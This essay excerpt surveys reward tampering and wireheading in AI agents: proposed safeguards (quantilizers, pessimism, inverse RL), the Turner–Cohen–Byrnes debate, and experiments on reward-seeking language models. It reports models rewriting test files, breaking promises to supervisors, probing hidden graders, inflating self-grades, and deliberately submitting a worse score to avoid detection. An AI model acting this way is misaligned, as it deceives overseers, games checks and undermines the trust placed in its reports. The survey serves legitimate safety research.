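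The proposed remedy restricts the agent's actions. The agent has one set of beliefs about which reward it will receive and another about which reward the true utility function would give. The two should agree in any untampered state, so the agent may take an action only if they agree in every state the action might lead to. If it loses with a fixed sensor, it is certain to receive 1, but its beliefs about utility give 1 a probability of only 1/3, so the action is forbidden. Among the permitted actions, the agent maximises utility averaged over its present beliefs, so it prefers the neutral position, which averages 0, to the alternative, which averages −1/3.

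In a toy experiment with 20 states, an ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state where its sensor reported the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with a working sensor. To match the two sets of beliefs, the experimenters needed two states they knew were untampered.

#### Whether the proximal hypothesis comes back

Cohen told Hear This Idea that reward is just an observation that the agent's algorithm treats as evidence about its goal, and that the agent can intervene in any such observation. One of the candidate utility functions, with probability q, could be "the number the camera sees". If the box displays 0.6 and the agent covers the camera with a piece of paper that reads 1, it is certain to receive a reward of 1, but its beliefs about utility give 1 a probability of q. The restriction forbids covering the camera unless q is exactly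 1. The proximal hypothesis can therefore still be among the candidates, but the agent can neither test it this way nor act on it.

An accidental sensor error could undo this. The theorem covers only a single action followed by a single reward. If the agent carried its beliefs forward, and a smear on the lens made the software read 0.3 as 0.8, the distal function would have predicted the wrong reward. The agent would rule it out permanently, q could rise to 1, and the paper would be allowed. The proposal assumes that sensors go wrong only when the agent deliberately interferes with them, which is a strong assumption to make about a camera.

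An agent that judges every plan by its present beliefs about utility may see no benefit in learning more about its goals. *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich but doesn't know whether its customer is at home or at work. The drone could find out for a small loss of utility, but it sees no reason to, because its present utility function rates both destinations equally. Such an agent might even try to stop itself learning, so that its later versions kept the same goals.

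*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves that an agent that maximises expected true reward, using observed reward only as evidence, can fail badly when a limited number of states report a false reward. If the agent cannot find out which states are corrupt, it settles on whichever observed reward seems the best sign of a high true reward. In the worst case, a corrupt state supplies that observed reward, and the agent does nearly as badly as possible.

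The agent can do much better if it checks each state's reward from other states. If at most three states corrupt the evidence, observing each state from seven different states is enough, because at least four of the observations must be right. A single observation from a state known to be safe, such as the designers' laboratory, would also be enough. Checking works less well if the corruption moves with the agent, like the fake diamonds taped over its view, because most of its observations might then be false.

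### Inverse reinforcement learning

Cohen and colleagues discuss five ways to avoid tampering: myopia, imitation, quantilization, risk aversion and inverse reinforcement learning. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent watches what a person does, infers the reward function that would explain it, and then maximises that function, so there is no reward signal to seize.

Researchers have disagreed about whether such an agent would tamper. Some argue that it would not, because it uses its senses only as evidence about what the person wants and so has no incentive to corrupt them. Others reply that it still has to rely on its senses, and Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues give an example in which those senses mislead it.

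An agent and a person move together between two places, A and B. Whenever they are in B, the agent sees the person try to stay, yet half the time they end up in A. The person may want to stay but succeed only half the time, or may be trying to leave and succeed half the time, while the agent's senses are faulty in B. Both explanations predict everything the agent sees. If the agent considers faulty senses less likely, it concludes that the person prefers B and keeps them both there permanently.

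The senses in this example are faulty by accident, but an agent that took its observations at face value could also gain by causing the fault. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* makes this point about inverse reinforcement learning and about agents that ask a person what to do. The proximal hypothesis then becomes "the person wants whatever my camera shows them choosing".

Inferring what people want is difficult even when an agent's observations are accurate. In *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou and Li note that the inferred reward often misses the purpose of the task, and propose using demonstrations to derive a set of candidate rewards instead of fitting a single one. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) aims to infer rewards from any kind of behaviour, including behaviour that serves the person's goals badly. Both methods would help an agent interpret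 accurate observations, but neither would by itself stop the agent from preferring misleading ones.

### Quantilization and imitation

A quantilizer picks a plan at random from the top fraction q of a baseline, ranked by expected reward, instead of searching for the best plan. The baseline is a probability distribution over plans that the designers trust, such as the plans a competent person might choose. Under the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), the quantilizer divides the baseline probability of each plan above the cut-off by q and gives every plan below it probability 0.

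No plan can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the baseline. Suppose the trusted person would tamper with probability one in a million, and tampering has the highest expected reward. A maximiser would be certain to tamper, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would tamper with probability 1 in 10,000. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely to be safe, but the most selective choice might be the rotten one.

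The limit applies to a single choice. If the agent quantilizes five times in a row with q = 0.01, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 10 billion times more likely than in the baseline, so the limit guarantees little. To avoid this, the agent would have to choose a long plan all at once, and the designers would need a baseline they trusted for plans of that length. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where such a baseline would come from.

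Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues analyse a version that needs no trusted person. Their agent explores, lists every state with an observed reward above a threshold, picks one at random and stays there. If at most 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt and high rewards are common, in the long run it loses on average at most about 6 per cent of the maximum reward.

They also tried the quantilizer in a grid world where several tiles had a true reward of 0.9 and one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. An agent using Q-learning averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.01. With a threshold of 0.8, the quantilizer averaged the same observed reward but a true reward of 0.77. Its results varied a lot between runs, because in some runs the agent happened to pick the corrupt tile and stayed on it. A longer version of the paper leaves open how an agent could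 set the threshold for itself.

The main practical objection to quantilizers is poor performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, notes that they weaken an agent's planning everywhere, including where strong planning would be harmless, and concludes that they are probably not worth the lost performance.

A quantilizer with q = 1 imitates its baseline. An imitator predicts what a person would do in its situation and does that. If its predictions are accurate, it tampers about as often as the person would. It also has a version of the proximal hypothesis, since its training data might show what the person did or only what the computer recorded. But if it only predicts, and doesn't choose its outputs for their effect on later records, it has no incentive to make the records differ from what the person did.

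An imitator's ability depends on the people it copies. Cohen told Hear This Idea that reinforcement learning is the natural method for someone who wants a system to pursue a long-term goal and doesn't "just want to imitate a human doing that". Developers who want plans that no person would think of will therefore be tempted to add some optimisation, for example by using a quantilizer with a smaller q.

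### Pessimism

Cohen's pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by whichever plausible model predicts the least reward, can optimise without copying anyone. Suppose the box displays 0.6, and the agent could raise it to 0.8 with some useful work:

| Plan | Distal model predicts | Proximal model predicts | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the work | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cover the camera with a 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
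| Do both | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

An agent that averaged the two models would both work and cover the camera. The pessimist won't cover the camera instead of working, but on these figures it is indifferent to covering the camera while it works. To rule that out, it needs at least one other plausible model, such as one in which the designers find the paper and switch the agent off. The pessimist takes that model fully into account even if it is much less likely than the others.

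This depends on which models count as plausible. If there are too few, nothing discourages the agent from covering the camera, but if there are too many, every plan leads to disaster in some model and the agent has no basis for doing anything useful. The distal model also has to remain in the set. A pessimistic agent has little reason to run an experiment that might refute that model, but an accident such as the smeared lens could still refute it, and covering the camera would then look better than working.

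Risk aversion in the narrower sense, where each extra unit of return adds less utility than the one before, differs from pessimism because it makes an agent dislike gambles even when it has only one model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* mentions training agents to do well under robust criteria, which is closer to pessimism. After working out some of the theory, Cohen told Hear This Idea that he was trying pessimistic reinforcement learning in practice and finding it "tricky". He was struggling to efficiently run the agent's world model, which has to track its own uncertainty.

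## Whether trained systems pursue reward

The designs above restrain an agent that plans for reward, or give it a different objective. Developers would need them less if training by reward rarely produced such an agent. Alex Turner, who also worked on the theorems about power-seeking, has argued since 2022 that this training usually doesn't produce one. If he is right, the calculations about seizing reward apply to few real systems.

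### Turner's objection

Suppose a designer rewards Turner's trash-collecting agent by pressing a button, and the trained agent understands exactly how the button works and could press it itself. The agent has to judge that plan with the routines that training strengthened, which are about finding trash and putting it away, and pressing the button puts no trash away. The agent may also foresee that the extra reward would strengthen its habit of pressing buttons and lead it to put away less trash later, which gives it a reason to leave the button alone if it cares about trash.

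Turner thinks an agent is most likely to start caring about reward if it already makes some decisions by thinking about reward. When someone goes out for pizza to see their friends, the pleasure of eating reinforces the thoughts about friends and pizza that led them there. If they went because they expected pleasure, it reinforces pursuing pleasure. Receiving reward does not by itself make an agent think about reward. Few people expect an agent that always put away trash in a blue room to learn to pursue blue walls, though it could learn that just as well as it could learn to pursue reward.

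He also answers two arguments for the opposite view. One relies on theorems showing that certain RL algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest return. The proofs assume that the agent explores thoroughly enough to discover every large reward, including the reward from tampering. A real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so the theorems don't apply to real agents.

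The other argument is that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as obtaining reward. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet most people don't make that their aim.

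Turner's objection is mainly about algorithms such as PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust a system's behaviour directly instead of having it plan with a model of the world. He accepts that AIXI would tamper with its reward, because it is defined as a reward maximiser. He also expects trained agents to care about reward a little, as a secondary motive.

In 2025 Turner added a more important qualification. Before RL begins, a language model has learned from a huge amount of human text, so it may already be able to think about rewards and graders, and RL could then reinforce those thoughts. He says he hadn't understood this in 2022, and that the question is empirical.

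### Cohen's two replies

When a host of Hear This Idea put Turner's objection to him, Cohen first returned to the example of the agent that plays unfamiliar video games. That agent has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it could interfere with that observation. He also gave the example of a chatbot that takes hearing "perfect, that's great" as the sign of success. The chatbot could gain by controlling what its microphone picks up, even without any concept of reward.

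This reply extends the problem to any signal an agent uses to learn its goal. But an agent can use a signal as evidence without wanting the signal itself. A player might treat the score as evidence of what the game's designers intended, and see no point in forging it. The reply also barely covers systems that stop receiving such signals once training ends. Cohen expects those systems to be of limited use in some settings, because they can't correct a mistaken idea of their goal.

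His second reply is that an agent is unlikely to get far more reward than any person could unless it tries to. He would want "pretty tremendous evidence" before giving up this view, though he makes an exception for narrowly trained systems such as a chess program.

How much this proves depends on how many important systems resemble the chess program. An agent could collect a great deal of reward for tidying just by being very keen on tidiness, as long as tidiness and reward always went together. The reply is stronger for a system trained on thousands of tasks that share only a grader, because no single liking would earn it reward on all of them. Turner accepts that broad training might reinforce thoughts about reward more than thoughts about any one task, but adds that it would also favour an agent with a separate liking for each rewarded activity.

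Cohen also disputes the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can test a trait only in real lives, and it has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks. An RL algorithm with a good model of the world can invent situations in which reward no longer coincides with the things that usually accompany it, and train the agent on those situations in advance. He therefore expects better algorithms to be much faster than evolution at discarding policies that don't maximise reward. This forecast concerns algorithms that train on imagined situations, whereas Turner's case is clearest for those that don't.

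### Agents that keep learning

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, has considered agents that learn by RL throughout their lives. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading RL researchers, expect such agents to surpass today's language models. Each agent has a reward function and a value function, which it learns from past rewards and uses to judge plans. After the agent acts, it compares the reward it gets with the reward it expected and revises the value function.

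An agent judges an action by its current values, and the experience revises those values only afterward. This delay matters for tampering. Someone can reject an addictive drug because of their current values, as Hibbard does with meth, but if they try it anyway, the experience changes those values and they want more. Byrnes thinks tampering works the same way. An agent could understand tampering and avoid it indefinitely, but one that tampered even once would probably keep doing so.

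He imagines an agent that gets reward whenever somebody presses a big red button on the wall. The agent will probably come to want the button pressed, and will take control of the button if it can. It won't necessarily want to break open the wall and short-circuit the wire behind the button, even if it installs similar buttons itself and knows what the wire does. On this view, Turner is right that the agent doesn't aim at the reward signal, but the agent still takes control of part of the reward process. Once it controls the button, it has much the same reason to guard it as Cohen's agent has to guard the camera.

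A reader objected that this is a delicate balance, since a slightly smarter agent might target the wire instead of the button. Byrnes replied that nobody gets addicted to a drug just by understanding it. That seems right, but an agent that learns for years has many chances to tamper by accident. Even then, it won't necessarily become addicted. Metoyer's gridworld agents could reset their needs at will but did not end up doing so constantly.

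When developers notice bad behaviour, they currently change the reward or the training environment. Byrnes mainly worries that an agent able to foresee these corrections would plan around them, whatever it wanted and whether or not it thought about reward. It might hide its intentions until nobody could stop it. He expects such agents to be indifferent to people unless somebody finds a reward function that makes kindness rewarding in itself. He doesn't say the same of present language models, which he thinks get most of their behaviour from imitating human text, so experiments on them test his argument only indirectly.

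### Training environments that can be gamed

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, a study with an author from Anthropic, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) examined whether teaching a model good principles protects it from learning to cheat. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to follow a written constitution that included the rule "Never Game an Evaluation". They then gave it RL on multi-step coding tasks where it could earn reward by cheating. Afterwards, they gave it new programming problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating.

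The training raised the rate of cheating on one set of problems from 3 to 38 per cent in a version of the model without the constitution. The models with the constitution also learned to cheat. Rewarding them for following the constitution during the same training did not reduce their cheating, and automated monitors caught a smaller share of their cheats than of the original model's.

This is evidence of reward hacking, but it doesn't show whether the models were aiming at reward, because Turner's account also predicts that a model rewarded for cheating will develop a habit of it. The original model's cheating rose only slightly on short writing tasks unlike the training environments. That looks more like a habit tied to coding than a general pursuit of reward, although the model already cheated often on the writing tasks before the training.

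The same problem occurs in ordinary training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model from Xiaomi, says that the model tended to hack its reward in early experiments. When it had to fix a bug in a published program, it sometimes downloaded a later version and copied the fix. The tests still ran as written, so this too was hacking rather than tampering. The developers used a second agent to search the environments for exploits, and kept fixing them until it found no more.

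### Changing what a model believes about its grader

An experimenter can test whether a model is aiming for reward or acting out of habit by changing what it believes will earn reward and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this at Apollo Research and OpenAI in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs.

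When the prompt stated the grader's preferences, some models recognised it as a test, and one sided with the user because it thought graders would reward doing so. The experimenters therefore used training to give models beliefs about the grader's preferences. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing code and the company's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate.

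The grader's preferences had to conflict with someone else's. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from its documents that EU law favoured a certain style, and inferred that the leadership must favour it too.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of the RL run that produced OpenAI's model o3, before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Which side they took in conflicts between other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed little, which makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents.

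They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then either keep its promise and fail a coding task or break it and succeed. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case the documents gave the leadership the opposite preference. The late version already broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it saw any documents, so the more striking result is the drop to 9 per cent when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. In that case it usually gave up the task. In some of its reasoning it recalled the preferences of both the grader and the leadership and chose to follow the grader's. A second test, about falsifying reports, had similar results.

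This is difficult to explain as a habit of finishing tasks or being honest. Turner's test for a "reward optimizer" is whether an agent reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward, and the late version came close to passing it here. But the experiment compared the grader with only a few alternatives, so it doesn't show that reward was the model's main aim. Breaking the promise left the grader intact, so the experiment doesn't show tampering. It also doesn't show any attempt to protect future reward.

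#### Models that had learned to edit their tests

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately used RL to train two models on coding tasks, rewarding any solution that passed the tests. Both learned to rewrite the test files, which is reward tampering. Højmark and colleagues measured how far these models shifted their coding style toward what the grader supposedly preferred. The average shift for gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of the model in Khursheed and colleagues' study, rose from 33 percentage points before the RL to 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15.

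The documents covered matters such as loops and never mentioned test files, so a model that had learned only to rewrite tests would have no reason to follow its grader's preferences about loops. The gpt-oss-120b result therefore suggests that rewarding one form of tampering can make a model try to satisfy the grader more generally, though the much smaller shift in Kimi K2.5 suggests that this does not always happen.

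The method has several weaknesses. Training on the documents might change a model in ways unrelated to its beliefs, and the experimenters needed many attempts to get reliable results. If a new model showed no shift, they couldn't be sure if the documents had failed to work or the model wasn't seeking reward. Most of the tasks were short, and the rising trend comes from a single training run.

### Attention to graders in other models

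Højmark and colleagues also summarise findings from developers' own tests. They report that Anthropic found signs inside Claude Opus 4.8 that it was taking a grader into account in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. Claude Fable 5 had distinct internal representations for environments that were easier and harder to game. When Anthropic suppressed this model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. This is better evidence than the presence of the representation alone, because it shows that the representation helped the model earn reward.

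Some models have investigated their graders. Versions of o3 from the RL run searched for or read the grading program in up to a third of attempts on some tests. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about secret tests. In August 2026, METR reported that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked.

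Reading a scorer doesn't change it, so reading alone is closer to hacking than to tampering. A tampering agent would also read the scorer first, as preparation. GPT-5.6 Sol's early submissions slightly resemble such preparation, since they gathered information that could help with a later submission.

### When a model's own grade is its reward

Some training methods ask a model to evaluate its own work, which gives it direct influence over the reward process. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a simple result about when an agent should use that influence. Suppose that:

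1. rewards lie between 0 and 1;
2. one action always gives an observed reward of 1, whatever else happens;
3. ordinary work gives at most r, which is less than 1;
4. the first action is available in every situation.

An agent that manipulates the reward at every step has a return of 1/(1−γ). If it works for one step first, its return is at most r + γ/(1−γ), even if it does as well as possible afterwards. The difference is at least

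1/(1−γ) − r − γ/(1−γ) = 1 − r.

So manipulation is better for every discount factor below 1, including 0. This matches the case in the standing example where an attempt is certain to succeed. With r = 0.7, the agent there gives up at least 0.3 in reward for each step it works. The result doesn't cover attempts that can fail. The agent also has nothing to protect, because nobody can ever take the manipulating action away.

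Africa and Ting then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and write one-sentence summaries of news stories. In one condition, each model graded its own answers from 0 to 1, and the grade became its reward. In a second, it also graded itself, but an external score determined the reward. In a third, the external score determined the reward and the model did not grade itself.

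When Llama graded its own summaries and those grades determined its reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its external score was about 0.05. With external rewards and no self-grading, it scored about 0.20. Its self-grades on summaries exceeded the external score by about 0.55 even when they didn't affect its reward, and by about 0.92 when they did. Much of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and control of the reward added roughly 0.37. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the inflation was much smaller, at about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75 per cent of the answers right, so a model can tamper with its reward without abandoning its task.

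We can count this as tampering because the grade was part of the reward process, though the experimenters had let the model write it. The result is weak evidence about the models' goals. The experimenters trained them with REINFORCE, which makes an output more likely when it leads to more reward than usual. This would have trained a model to write higher grades even if it had no information about what the grades were for.

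### What kind of reward the models trained for

In Africa and Ting's experiment, each round ended with a single reward, and the grade in one round did not affect the rewards available in the next. Redwood's models earned reward when their solution to a coding task passed the tests, and in the o3 run an automated grader scored the model's outputs. An agent that learned exactly this kind of objective would care about the reward for its current task, rather like BoMAI, and would have no reason to secure the rewards for later tasks. The horizon a system learns may differ from the one it trained with, but these rewards gave the models little direct incentive to protect a long stream of future rewards.

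The theory predicts an agent that gives up some reward now to keep control of its reward process later. None of these experiments offered a model that choice. The nearest case comes from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, cited by Højmark and colleagues. The model obtained a task's correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Accepting a lower score to avoid detection is similar to the trade-off the theory predicts, but it happened within one task, and the model was protecting a stolen set of answers rather than a reward process it controlled.

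A model might also please its grader for another purpose, such as stopping developers from changing its goals. Højmark and colleagues call this instrumental reward-seeking, and their method can't distinguish it from wanting reward for its own sake, because both make a model follow the grader while somebody is watching. If the grader lost its power over the model, a model that had only been protecting its other goals could ignore the grader, while one that valued reward itself might try to take over the reward process. For the latter possibility, Højmark and colleagues cite *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), an earlier study of reward tampering by Denison and co-authors.
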